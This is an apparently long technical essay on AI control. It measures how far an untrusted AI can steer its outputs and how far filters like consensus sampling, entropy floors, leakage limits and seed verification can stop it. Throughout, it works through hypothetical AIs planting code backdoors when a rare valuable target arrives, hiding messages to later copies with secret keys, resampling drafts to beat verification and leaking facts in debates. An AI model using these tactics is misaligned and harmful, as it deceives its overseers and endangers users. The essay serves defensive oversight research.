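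Vyas and colleagues also describe a filter that an overseer could adapt to an untrusted AI. The filter draws an answer from the AI and keeps it with probability 2^k · Q(y)/P(y), or with certainty if that number is above 1. It repeats this until it keeps an answer. Suppose the AI always writes a backdoor that the trusted model writes with probability 2^−20. With k = 10, the filter keeps each draw with probability 2^−10, but every draw is the backdoor, so the filter releases it after about a thousand attempts. The theorem accounts for this by adding log2(1/ν) to k, where ν is the share of draws that the filter keeps. Here the guarantee is 20 bits, which gives no protection because it allows the backdoor's probability to rise from 2^−20 to 1. An overseer should therefore stop after a fixed number of attempts and return nothing if the filter has not kept an answer.

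A guarantee relative to a baseline also fails when the baseline produces the unwanted output. If a user pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks for a copy, even the safe model will copy it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows a less obvious failure. A training method can produce models that store each work under a description of its ideas and recite the work when given that description. Only one of the two models has stored the work, so their output probabilities for that prompt barely overlap. Taking the smaller probability for each output and rescaling can then leave the memorised text as the only possible output. The theorem still holds, but k depends on the prompt, and for this prompt it is too large to give any useful protection.

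Cohen also proved that a small fixed k isn't enough when a user can ask many questions. Each answer may leak up to k bits, and a user who knows nothing about the training data can eventually reconstruct all of it. Near access-freeness still protects against a single prompt chosen independently of the data, and Cohen grants that it may be useful in many natural settings.

### Consensus sampling

An overseer may have several models and believe that most of them are safe without knowing which. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give an algorithm for this case, and it does produce a ratio-type bound. With three models, of which the overseer assumes two are safe, each round works as follows:

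1. Pick one of the three models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Ask all three models how likely they were to give that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest figures divided by the average of all three.

If the algorithm accepts no answer in R rounds, it abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that for every set of unsafe answers, the probability of returning one is at most R times the average probability under the two safest models. Apart from abstentions, this amounts to a max-divergence of at most log2 R from a mixture of the safe models.

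Suppose the third model always writes a backdoor that each of the other two writes with probability 2^−20. Each round draws the backdoor about a third of the time and accepts it with probability about 3 · 2^−20, so it releases the backdoor with probability 2^−20. Over R = 16 rounds, the probability of releasing it is at most 2^−16.

This is the same cap as for best-of-16 because, as the proof shows, the algorithm behaves exactly as if the safe models had written R answers and an adversary had then either picked one or forced an abstention. An unsafe model can therefore influence the result only by choosing among R + 1 options, which also limits any hidden message to log2(R + 1) bits, or about 4.1 bits for R = 16.

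Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images with hidden credit card numbers. Two sources drew ordinary images from the same model, and a third used a method that hides a 67-bit number in a normal-looking picture. Picking a source at random would give an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no images with hidden numbers on 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were identical and the third put all its probability on images that the others would almost never produce.

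Two independently trained models may agree much less. Suppose two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, where overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. The chance of abstaining is then at most 0.9^R, or about 19% for R = 16. For long texts, the overlap can be so small that the algorithm nearly always abstains. The safe models also have to be safe on the same prompt, and Kalai and colleagues warn that some jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) work on many models at once.

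*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less often. In one version, when no answer passes, the algorithm flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected answers. The ratio cap then no longer holds. Suppose R = 1 and one model always writes a backdoor that the two safe models never write. The algorithm draws the backdoor a third of the time and always rejects it, but returns it after half of those rejections, so the user receives it one time in six.

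### What a ratio cap costs

A ratio cap limits unusually good answers as strictly as harmful ones. If a trusted model solves a problem one time in ten, best-of-16 with a reliable score solves it 81% of the time. If the trusted model solves it once in a million attempts, best-of-16 succeeds at most 16 times in a million. An AI that solves such a problem reliably is about 20 bits from the trusted model, and a 20-bit cap would also let it insert, every time, a backdoor that the trusted model would produce once in a million attempts. Kalai and colleagues regard this limitation as unavoidable, since the only model that gives a brilliant answer could also be the malicious one.

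The cap works best when good answers are much more common under the baseline than harmful ones. Suppose a trusted model finds an excellent solution once in 1,000 attempts and writes a certain backdoor once in a billion. Capping max-divergence at 10 bits allows the excellent solution nearly every time and limits the backdoor to about one attempt in a million. Capping KL divergence at 10 bits would allow the excellent solution just as often, but an AI could instead write the backdoor more than a third of the time.

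Enforcing a loose cap by sampling also takes a lot of computation. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 has to draw about 1,000 answers from the baseline to find one in its top share, and a cap of 20 bits would take about a million.

Length is a more common obstacle, because differences in style add up over many tokens. If an AI's word choice diverges from the trusted model's by an average of 0.05 bits per token, the KL divergence for a 1,000-token program is 50 bits and the max-divergence is at least as large, even if both models always write equally safe code. Grouping programs by behaviour removes most of that distance. The overseer can also apply the cap only to short, tightly specified outputs. Kalai and colleagues suggest yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas, where independently trained models are more likely to agree.

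Even a text that will almost certainly never appear can determine the max-divergence. If an AI gives some text with probability 2^−60 and the trusted model gives it with probability 2^−100, the max-divergence is at least 40 bits. Vyas and colleagues accept that the measure may be too strict for some uses and may rule out models that are arguably safe. An overseer can let the AI exceed the cap on answers whose total probability is at most a small δ, which changes the limit to P(B) ≤ 2^d · Q(B) + δ. With δ at one in a billion, the rare text no longer matters, and the limit on the probability of harm rises by one in a billion.

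## Random to whom: what the AI itself knows

An answer can be unpredictable to an overseer but predictable to the AI that gives it. Suppose a task has 1,024 acceptable programs, numbered from 0 to 1,023, and an AI wants to send a ten-bit message to a later copy of itself. The two copies share a secret key of ten random bits. The AI flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1, then writes the program with the resulting number. The later copy reverses the flips and reads the whole message. To anyone without the key, all 1,024 programs are equally likely whatever the message is, so the Shannon entropy and the min-entropy are both ten bits, the maximum. For the AI, which knows the message and the key, both entropies are zero.

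An AI can do harm in a similar way. Suppose one of the 1,024 programs has a backdoor, and one task in 1,024 is for a server the AI wants to enter. The AI writes the backdoored program for that server and picks evenly among the other 1,023 programs for everyone else. Over all tasks, each program comes up one time in 1,024, as it would under uniform choice. But that server always gets the backdoor, instead of getting it one time in 1,024.

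An AI could use a pseudorandom function to stretch a 128-bit key into millions of choices that no feasible statistical test can distinguish from fair coin tosses. Cryptographers can measure this apparent randomness with HILL entropy. As Reyzin describes it, a distribution has k bits of HILL entropy if no program of limited size can distinguish it from a distribution with k bits of min-entropy. That is good enough for many cryptographic uses because the attacker doesn't have the key, but here the AI does.

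### Conditional min-entropy

A rule against steering therefore has to measure the randomness that remains for someone who knows what the AI knows. The AI's state, S, is everything that can influence its choice before any fresh randomness arrives, including the task, its purpose and any secret key. Someone who knows that the AI is in state s can guess the answer Y correctly with probability max P(y|s), the probability of the most likely answer in that state.

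Conditional min-entropy has two common forms. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, average the guessing probability over the states and then take the logarithm:

H_avg(Y|S) = −log2 Σ P(s) · max P(y|s)

The worst-case form, which Reyzin credits to Renato Renner and Stefan Wolf, is the min-entropy in the most predictable state:

H_worst(Y|S) = the smallest value of log2(1/max P(y|s)) for any state s

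The order of the steps in the average form matters. Dodis and colleagues describe a 1,000-bit string that is completely known half the time and random the other half. Averaging the two min-entropies, 0 and 1,000, would give 500 bits of security, even though a single guess succeeds slightly more than half the time. Averaging the guessing probabilities before taking the logarithm gives just under 1 bit.

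Even so, the average form falls only slightly for the AI that targets one server. A guess is certain to be right for the valuable server and has a 1 in 1,023 chance otherwise, so the average chance is 2/1,024 and H_avg is 9 bits, one below the maximum. Dodis and colleagues prove that learning something with at most 2^λ possible values lowers the average form by at most λ bits. Whether the server is valuable is a yes-or-no fact, so learning it can lower the average form by at most one bit. The worst-case form is zero because the guess is certain to be right when the server is the valuable one.

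The next table gives the average form for an AI that has no randomness in one state, which has probability 0.001, and the stated min-entropy in every other state.

| Min-entropy in all other states (bits) | Average form (bits) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.96 |
| 10 | 8.98 |
| 20 | 9.96 |
| 100 | 9.97 |

The AI in the first row would pass a floor of 4.9 bits on the average form, but all four would fail a floor of 10 bits. In general, a floor of k bits lets an AI steer completely in states with a total probability of up to 2^−k. An overseer can also use the average to bound the min-entropy in most states. If H_avg is 30 bits, the min-entropy is at least 20 bits except in states with a total probability of at most 2^−10, about one in a thousand.

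Whether this is acceptable depends on where the harm is. The average form does limit the overall probability of harm. Suppose it is d bits below log2 N, and in every state at most a share b of the N acceptable answers are harmful. Then the earlier limit for harmful sets holds on average over the states, so the probability of harm is at most 2^d · b, even if the state determines which answers are harmful.

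In the server example, an average deficiency of 1 bit limits the probability that a task puts the backdoor on the valuable server to 2/1,024. Under uniform choice, the probability would be about one in a million, because the valuable server must come up and the draw must then pick the backdoor. A worst-case deficiency of 1 bit would limit it to about two in a million. An overseer who thinks an AI might behave well until a rare opportunity arrives therefore needs a limit on the worst-case deficiency.

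The worst-case form can be too strict, because a single state that will almost never occur can reduce it to zero. Reyzin mentions a smooth version that ignores bad combinations of state and answer with a total probability of at most ε. This is safe only if ε is far smaller than the probability of the opportunities the overseer is worried about.

### How far a hidden purpose changes the answer

An AI that writes the same clear, safe program every time has zero conditional min-entropy, yet it may have no hidden purpose. An overseer could instead try to measure how much the answer Y depends on the hidden purpose Z. Z has to include any secret key, because in the first example the program is independent of the message when the key is left out, so every measure of dependence between them is zero.

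Mutual information is the Shannon measure of dependence. It is the number of bits by which the Shannon entropy of Z falls, on average, for someone who sees Y:

I(Z;Y) = H(Z) − H(Z|Y)

Min-entropy leakage is instead the logarithm of the factor by which seeing Y raises the chance of guessing Z on the first try.

Min-entropy and Shannon entropy can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) compares two programs that handle a secret number. For a secret of 64 random bits, the first program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1, while the second always prints the last nine bits.

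| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 8.17 | 9 |
| Min-entropy leakage (bits) | 61 | 9 |
| Chance of guessing the secret from the output | 1/8 | 2^−55 |

Both programs are deterministic, so the mutual information equals the Shannon entropy of the output. An eighth of the time, the first program prints one of 2^61 secrets, each with a surprise of 64 bits, which adds 8 bits to the average. The rest of the time it prints 1, with a surprise of 0.19 bits, which adds 0.17. By this measure, the first program looks slightly safer than the second, although it reveals the whole secret one time in eight. Likewise, an AI that passes on a whole 64-bit message in one answer out of eight would look safer than one that always passes on nine bits.

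Min-entropy also misses some differences between programs. Smith points out that a program that always prints all but the last three bits of the secret leaks 61 bits, the same as the first program. Someone allowed eight guesses would prefer the output of the program that omits three bits. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first program may be more useful, because its output shows when the secret is known.

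Min-entropy leakage can also be zero when the output plainly depends on the secret. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) discusses a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 7% of people without it. If only one person in 125 has cancer, "no cancer" is the best guess whatever the result, so the test doesn't improve the chance of guessing right. Similarly, if an overseer is already fairly sure that an AI has no hidden purpose, the AI's answers could be very different if it had one, and the leakage would still be zero.

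### Maximal leakage

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, remove the dependence on what the observer is trying to guess. Their maximal leakage considers every fact related to Z, including ones related only by chance, and takes the largest factor by which seeing Y can raise the probability of guessing that fact. The definition covers infinitely many cases, but they prove that it reduces to a short formula:

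L(Z→Y) = log2 Σ max P(y|z)

For each answer, you take its highest probability under any purpose the AI could have, then add up these probabilities over all the answers. How likely each purpose is doesn't matter, as long as it is possible. For the cancer test, the sum is 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83, and its base-2 logarithm gives 0.87 bits.

Maximal leakage is zero only if Y is independent of Z. It is never less than the mutual information and can be far greater. Suppose an AI secretly favours one of two suppliers, each equally likely to be the favourite, and recommends its favourite 51% of the time. The maximal leakage is log2(1.02), or 0.029 bits, while the mutual information is about 0.0003 bits, roughly a hundredth as much. Issa and colleagues show that the ratio between the two has no upper limit.

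They also prove that maximal leakage limits the gain for every payoff that is never negative. For steering, let g(z, y) be the payoff to purpose z when the AI gives answer y. The comparison is with the best single answer that someone could choose without knowing z. The proof takes two lines:

average payoff = Σ_y Σ_z P(z) · P(y|z) · g(z, y)

≤ Σ_y [max P(y|z)] · [average of g(z, y) over z]

The second bracket is at most the best payoff from a single fixed answer, and the first brackets add up to 2^L. So by steering toward its hidden purpose, the AI can get at most 2^L times the payoff of that fixed answer. If there are 1,024 equally likely purposes and a different program serves each one, a fixed program serves the AI's purpose one time in 1,024. With 3 bits of maximal leakage, the AI can raise this to at most one time in 128.

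Computer scientists had already proved a similar result, known as the Miracle Theorem, for payoffs between 0 and 1 that depend on the secret itself. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) builds a family of measures from different payoffs, and maximal leakage is the largest of them.

A limit on min-entropy deficiency also limits maximal leakage. If the deficiency is at most d bits in every state, no answer has a probability above 2^d/N, whatever the AI's purpose. The sum in the formula has N terms, each at most 2^d/N, so it is at most 2^d and the maximal leakage is at most d bits. With a trusted model Q as the baseline, each term is at most 2^d · Q(y), so the sum is again at most 2^d.

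If the Shannon deficiency is at most d bits in every state, the mutual information is also at most d bits, but the maximal leakage can be much larger. Suppose an AI could have any of 2^20 purposes, each with its own favourite among 2^100 programs. It follows the coin-flip plan and writes the favourite 1% of the time. The Shannon deficiency is then 0.9 bits in every state, so the mutual information is at most 0.9 bits. The maximal leakage is 13.4 bits, and the AI serves its purpose about 10,000 times as often as any fixed program could. Channel capacity, which Pfau and Irving use for hidden messages, does not reflect this advantage either. It is the largest mutual information over all distributions of the purposes, so it is also at most 0.9 bits.

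Low leakage does not imply high min-entropy. Maximal leakage can equivalently be defined as the smallest d for which one baseline distribution is within a max-divergence of d bits of the AI's distribution under every purpose. The baseline can be any distribution, so an AI that writes the same program under every purpose has zero leakage, whether or not the program contains a backdoor.

The AI that targets one server has a maximal leakage of only 1 bit. The theorem measures its gain over the best fixed answer, which here is to write the backdoor on every task, and that gain is zero. A limit on leakage is therefore useful against hidden messages and against an AI whose possible purposes call for different answers. To limit a particular harm, the overseer still needs a deficiency limit in every state.

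How much a ratio matters also depends on the chance it multiplies. Alvim and colleagues describe a system that holds random ten-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one password. This multiplies two different chances by 1,024, an increase of ten bits in each case. The chance of guessing the entire list rises from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, which is still negligible, while the chance of guessing one user's password, when the guesser can choose which user, rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

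Adding noise is often a poor way to reduce leakage. Issa and colleagues model an eavesdropper who times the packets that a remote login sends, one for each keystroke. If the computer delays each packet by a random amount, using a simple queue, the timing always leaks more than 1.44 bits per keystroke. Releasing the packets in batches at fixed times can bring the leakage as close to zero as desired, though the packets wait longer. Batching works because it reduces the number of patterns that the eavesdropper can see. Converting programs to a normal form has the same advantage over rewording them at random.

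### Where the randomness should come from

An overseer who lets the AI supply its own randomness can't tell fresh random bits from bits generated with a secret key. Analysing the AI's code isn't a general way to tell them apart either. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011), in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*, prove that deciding whether a program's leakage stays below a given limit is at least as hard as counting problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. This holds for both mutual information and min-entropy leakage, even if the program has no loops and handles only true-or-false values.

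The alternative is to supply the randomness from outside. Language models already work this way. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a small program called the sampler then picks one, using numbers generated from a seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) explains that the probabilities and the seed together determine the choice, at least in principle. If the state S included the seed, the conditional min-entropy would therefore always be zero. Whether S should include it depends on whether the AI could have known the seed when it settled on its probabilities.

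The order of events should therefore be as follows:

1. The AI commits to a distribution. For a language model, fixing the model's weights and the prompt is enough, because together they determine the probability of every possible text.
2. The overseer draws a fresh seed from an independent source.
3. The sampler uses the seed to pick the answer.
4. A separate, trusted computer repeats the calculation with the same seed and checks that it gets the same answer.

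An AI that knew the seed before setting its probabilities could set them so that the seed led to an answer of its choice. This is much like a randomness source that depends on an extractor's seed.

Rinberg and colleagues developed this kind of check against a different threat, an attacker who takes over a company's servers and smuggles out a model's weights inside ordinary answers. Repeated runs don't always match exactly, because hardware rounds numbers in slightly different ways. The check therefore has to tolerate small differences, which leaves a little room for hidden information. In their tests on one model, the check still slowed the theft by a factor of more than 200.

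They note that the check offers no defence if the model itself is disposed to reveal its weights. Nor does it prevent steering, because a model can put all its probability on the backdoored program. Every seed then produces the backdoor, and the repeated run agrees each time. Verification shows that the answer was sampled honestly, but not how many different answers the model could have given.

A verified outside seed does make a secret key much less useful. In the first example, the AI used its key to settle on, say, program 700, while its choice looked uniform among 1,024 programs. With the outside seed, it can only be sure of getting program 700 by giving it a probability close to 1, and the trusted computer can read that probability. The overseer can apply the limit on min-entropy deficiency to the probabilities the AI assigns, which already depend on the AI's state.

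An AI that works in several steps could also get around the check by writing a draft with properly drawn tokens, reading it, and starting again until a draft contains the backdoor. Every token would pass verification and every draft could come from a nearly uniform distribution, but the AI would still have steered the file it hands over. The same cap applies as for best-of-n sampling, so an overseer who allows 1,000 drafts has to add about ten bits to the deficiency of a single draft.

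## Many tasks: when an average is the right measure

An AI writes programs for 100 independent tasks and gives a backdoored answer to each with probability 0.1. If one backdoor is enough for a disaster, the disaster is nearly certain, because the AI gets through all 100 tasks without one only about once in 38,000 runs. If the harm needs 30 backdoors, it almost never happens. The AI writes ten on average, and a Chernoff bound limits how often a count of independent events strays that far from its average:

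P(30 or more) ≤ 2^(−100 · D), where D = 0.3 · log2(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 · log2(0.7/0.9) = 0.222 bits

This comes to about 2 in 10 million. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, so a Shannon-type average gives the answer here.

### Harm that accumulates

Paul Christiano's essay *Low Stakes Alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. The period has to be much longer than the time developers need to collect new data and retrain the AI. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the outcome, k the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano wants the AI to fall short of an aligned one by at most an amount proportional to ρk√T. If T grows 100-fold, the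 permitted shortfall grows only tenfold, so the permitted loss per decision falls to a tenth. The goal means little if a single decision can ruin everything, because ρ is then as large as the total at stake.

Many low-stakes decisions can still add up to a very bad result. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps. Things in that world still deteriorate, through steps that humans don't understand.

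According to a footnote in *Unexploitable search*, any guarantee against all vulnerabilities in high-stakes settings would probably also protect against steering. In the comments, a defender of the post distinguished three requirements. The weakest is that the AI's answers cover nearly all the reasonable approaches to a task. The second is that the AI has difficulty serving the same hidden goal from one task to another, even if some flaw is always present. The strictest is a low total probability of harmful answers. The defender expected the first two to be manageable but doubted that the proposed method could achieve the third for code backdoors.

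Shannon entropy suits harm that accumulates. The limit for a single task was (d + 1)/log2(1/b), where d is the Shannon deficiency and b is the harmful share of the acceptable answers. Adding this up over T tasks with a total deficiency of D_total bits gives

expected number of harmful answers ≤ (D_total + T) / log2(1/b)

If each task in the example has 2^100 acceptable programs and one of them has the backdoor, the AI's Shannon deficiency is 9.53 bits per task, or 953 bits in total. The limit is then 10.5 harmful answers, close to the true average of ten. This limit holds however the AI spreads its deficiency over the tasks. The tasks don't have to be independent either, because the Shannon entropies of the answers, each conditional on the earlier ones, add up to the entropy of the whole record.

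The min-entropy of the whole record is a much poorer guide to the number of backdoors. This AI, which writes ten backdoors on average, has a min-entropy of 332 bits out of a possible 10,000. Another AI that always writes the backdoor on 97 tasks and chooses uniformly on the other three has almost the same min-entropy, 300 bits. Their Shannon entropies are 9,047 and 300 bits.

### Why the two entropies converge

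The most likely record for the first AI has a backdoor in all 100 programs. Its probability is 10^−100, so nobody will ever see it, yet it alone determines the min-entropy. In *Simple and Tight Bounds for Information Reconciliation and Privacy Amplification*, Renner and Wolf use smooth min-entropy, which disregards such outcomes. It excludes events with a total probability of at most ε, chosen to minimize the probability of the most likely remaining outcome.

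Records with 20 or more backdoors have a total probability of about 0.2%. Without them, the most likely record has 19 backdoors. Each backdoored answer has a surprise of 3.32 bits and each of the others has 100.15 bits, so the record's surprise is 19 × 3.32 + 81 × 100.15, or about 8,175 bits. This is 82 bits per task, compared with 3.3 bits when those records are included.

| Number of tasks | Min-entropy per task (bits) | Smooth min-entropy per task, ε = 0.002 (bits) | Shannon entropy per task (bits) |
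|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 90.5 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 82 | 90.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 89.6 | 90.5 |

The third column approaches the fourth because of the asymptotic equipartition property. The surprise of a record of independent answers is the sum of the answers' surprises. By the law of large numbers, this sum divided by the number of answers settles near the average surprise, which is the Shannon entropy. Nearly every record that occurs therefore has about the same probability, and the two entropies agree when all outcomes are equally likely. Renner and Wolf note that smooth min-entropy per draw tends to Shannon entropy as the number of draws grows, while ordinary min-entropy does not. Skórski (2017) writes in *Evaluating Entropy for True Random Number Generators* that the equipartition property also holds for some sources with dependent draws, if their statistics stay the same over time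 and their long-run frequencies match their probabilities.

This makes Shannon entropy useful even for cryptographic keys. Renner and Wolf prove that smooth min-entropy gives the number of nearly uniform bits one can extract from a source, apart from a small error term. An engineer with many independent samples can therefore plan with the Shannon entropy per sample.

The number of samples can be large, however. Holenstein and Renner (2018), in *On the Randomness of Independent Experiments*, prove that n independent draws from N possible values have a smooth min-entropy within δ bits per draw of the Shannon entropy if

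ε = 2^(−n · δ² / (2 · log2(N + 3)²))

For N = 2^100 and an ε of one in a million, getting within 10 bits per task takes about 4,000 tasks, and getting within 1 bit takes about 400,000. Holenstein and Renner use the coin-flip plan with a fair coin to show that nobody can improve the formula much in general. Skórski found faster convergence for sources whose entropy per draw is close to the maximum, as it should be in a random number generator.

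None of this helps if a single backdoor would be a disaster. The typical records are all about equally unlikely, but nearly all of them contain several backdoors. To keep the chance of any backdoor over 100 tasks to one in 1,000, the probability on each task would have to be about one in 100,000. A Shannon rule would then have to keep the deficiency below about 0.0008 bits per task, whereas a min-entropy floor of 17 bits for each answer would be enough.

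### When the AI links its answers

Renner and Wolf warn that in cryptography, assuming independent repetitions usually means restricting the adversary. For example, two people can agree on a secret key by sending each other single particles, such as photons. Treating the particles as independent draws assumes that an eavesdropper attacks each one separately and in the same way, but a real eavesdropper could vary the attack or target several particles at once. An AI that steers its answers has the same freedom. Two other AIs working on the same 100 tasks illustrate this.

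The first makes one random choice before it starts. With probability 0.1 it writes the backdoor on every task, and otherwise it chooses uniformly on all of them. The second chooses uniformly on 99 tasks and always writes the backdoor on the one that matters.

| AI | Shannon entropy of the record (bits) | Min-entropy of the record (bits) | Average number of backdoors | Probability of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
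| Separate coin for each task | 9,047 | 332 | 10 | at most 2 in 10 million |
| One coin for all tasks | 9,000 | 3.3 | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Fixed on one task | 9,900 | 9,900 | 1 | practically 0 |

Linking the tasks makes 30 backdoors hundreds of thousands of times as likely but lowers the Shannon entropy by only about half a percent. The average number of backdoors stays at ten, as the limit on the expected number requires, but the harm now comes all at once. A min-entropy floor for the whole record could catch this AI.

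No such floor could rule out the AI that is fixed on one task. That AI keeps 99% of the maximum by either measure, and smoothing makes no difference. Min-entropy limits the probability of the most likely whole record, and no record of this AI has a probability above 2^−9,900, though every record contains the backdoor. For a single task to be safe, the limit has to apply to that task.

### A floor for every answer

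Cryptographers call a sequence a block source, or a Chor–Goldreich source, if each block is unpredictable given all the earlier ones. In the notation of Chattopadhyay, Gurumukhani and Ringach (2023), in *On the Existence of Seedless Condensers*, the requirement is

H_min(X_i | X_1 = x_1, …, X_(i−1) = x_(i−1)) ≥ k for every block i and every possible past

Here a block is one whole answer. The AI fixed on one task fails on that task because its conditional min-entropy there is zero. The AI with a single coin fails from the second task on, because after one backdoor the next is almost certain.

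If every answer has a min-entropy deficiency of at most d bits, whatever came before, the probability of harm on each task is at most 2^d · b. The chance of any harmful answer in T tasks is then at most T · 2^d · b. With a harmful share b of one in a million and d = 10, this bound is about 10% over 100 tasks. To reduce the bound to one in 1,000, the overseer would have to lower d to 3.3 bits.

The rule also restores the Chernoff bound, even if the answers are not independent. If the probability of harm on each task is at most 0.1 after every possible history, the AI is no more likely to give at least 30 harmful answers in 100 tasks than a coin that lands heads 10% of the time is to land heads at least 30 times in 100 independent tosses. The history must include anything the AI knows in advance, such as a secret key.

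A block rule can avoid penalising an AI for being consistent if the overseer recounts N for each task, given the earlier answers. For example, if the first program stores its data in a particular format, the second has to read that format, so fewer answers to the second task are acceptable. If only one acceptable answer is left, the task has a deficiency of zero.

Looser versions of the rule exist, but they don't protect each individual task. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also study sources in which only some blocks meet the floor and an adversary who sees the earlier blocks picks the rest. They give the example of a blockchain, where honest participants contribute some blocks and attackers contribute others. If more than half of the blocks are uniformly random, some function can condense the sequence into a string with nearly full min-entropy. With half or fewer, no function can produce a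 string with much more than half of the maximum min-entropy. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) describes a model by Doron, Moshkovitz, Oh and Zuckerman that only requires the next symbol to be rarely easy to predict, averaged over positions and draws.

Both models allow a sequence in which one block out of 100 is fixed. This does no harm to a key, because the function mixes the fixed block with the others. But users run each of the AI's programs separately, and the fixed program might be the one for the valuable server.

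### Steering as a channel

Another way to limit an AI's steering over many tasks is to treat it as communication and cap the total number of bits the AI can send. Dalrymple would like to prove an upper bound on the KL divergence between the behaviour that users see and an average of all correct behaviours. Trusted random numbers would drive the AI's choices, so the process inside the system could pass on information only by biasing the distribution those choices are drawn from.

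To see why KL divergence limits what the AI can pass on, write P_z for its distribution of answers under hidden purpose z, P for the average of these distributions over all purposes, and Q for any fixed baseline. Then

average over z of KL(P_z‖Q) = I(Z;Y) + KL(P‖Q)

The last term is never negative, so if the divergence is at most d bits for every purpose, the answer Y carries at most d bits of mutual information about the purpose Z. The total budget for successive answers is the sum of their individual budgets.

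Such a budget works well against the theft of large files. Dalrymple has suggested that two bits a day might be acceptable. At that rate, sending one gigabyte would take about 11 million years, but a 128-bit key would take only 64 days.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, apply the channel view to debates in which one AI defends a claim and another cross-examines it before a weaker judge. They describe a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can honestly prove that it is while choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, a separate issue. They measure how much the judge could learn about this hidden fact by the mutual information between it and everything the judge sees.

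Their model debate follows a long computation one bit at a time. In each round, the first debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and a random number that both debaters help generate then determines the bit. If the cross-examiner thinks the probability is wrong, it can stop the debate and have the judge check that step. To reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact, the first debater adds a small amount Δ to every probability if the fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false.

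Holland and colleagues prove that a small enough Δ changes the debater's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. The information disclosed about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of rounds, until it nears the fact's entropy. The debater can therefore leak information steadily even if the report in every round is accurate and the final verdict is correct.

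The leak can be very slow. The theorem about winning covers, at most, values of Δ below 1/2,400. With Δ near that limit and an honest probability of 1/2 in every round, each bit discloses about 0.0000005 bits of information. A reader who knows the scheme could then guess the hidden fact correctly about 53% of the time after 10,000 rounds and about 80% of the time after a million.

An average gives the better estimate here. Over 10,000 rounds, the mutual information adds up to at most 0.005 bits, which is consistent with a guess barely better than chance. A limit on the largest log ratio would be 0.0012 bits per round, or 12 bits in total. Since the hidden fact contains only one bit, a 12-bit limit is no help in estimating how much the debater has disclosed. When an AI makes many small departures in both directions, most of them cancel, and a sum of worst cases doesn't account for this.

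As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the cross-examiner also challenge a persistent drift over the last W rounds, which requires the judge to check all W steps. Averaging shrinks random errors but not a constant tilt, so the smallest detectable tilt falls in proportion to 1/√W. In their theorem, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater with a detectable tilt wins less than 1% of the time. The theorem covers only a tilt that always points the same way. A debater could convey as much information with almost no drift by reversing the tilt on a schedule known to the reader.

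But disclosure can occur without steering. In another of their examples, a program searches a list at random and returns the first correct entry it finds. A hidden fact determines which half of the list contains three quarters of the correct entries. If both cases are equally likely, the position of the returned entry discloses 0.19 bits about that fact, even though the program picks uniformly among the correct entries.

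### When one bit is enough

In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described a program that handles a customer's confidential data and sends its own owner a bill. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. Lampson suggested reducing the capacity of any such channel that can't be closed, as far as the system's usefulness allows. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that reducing capacity may do little to limit harm when the program and its owner are capable AI agents.

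Unlike an ordinary program, an agent can work out which part of a record is most damaging and choose to leak it. If the agents sending and receiving the message both know which fact matters most, the message only has to carry the answer. One bit can reveal whether someone has a certain diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. It can also tell many copies of an AI which of two prepared plans to follow.

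According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender is not strategic, the agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on a damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most damaging fact available. The third condition is often easy to meet when the harm is spread over a large record, but much harder when a single yes-or-no fact causes most of the harm.

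Even the third condition is weaker than it sounds. A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of one bit, but a channel that carries half a bit still lets the receiver guess it correctly 89% of the time. Rare facts need even less capacity. A fact that is true of one customer in 1,000 has a Shannon entropy of 0.0114 bits, so a budget of 0.1 bits per message is almost nine times what an AI needs to reveal it with certainty.

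The note contains an argument but no new experiment, and Schroeder de Witt accepts that researchers already knew that leakage and harm can diverge. Moskowitz and Kang had argued in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone doesn't measure how vulnerable a system is, and they proposed adding a "small message criterion". Schroeder de Witt adds that the agents themselves choose what to send, and concludes that designers should limit what agents can achieve with whatever communication remains. For example, a bank could require a separate check before any one message can release a large payment.

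Part of this argument also counts against min-entropy. A rule that allows a min-entropy deficiency of one bit lets an AI control any yes-or-no property that half of the acceptable answers have, so the AI can send one bit with every answer without error. If that bit reveals a diagnosis, the rule gives no more protection than a one-bit limit on capacity.

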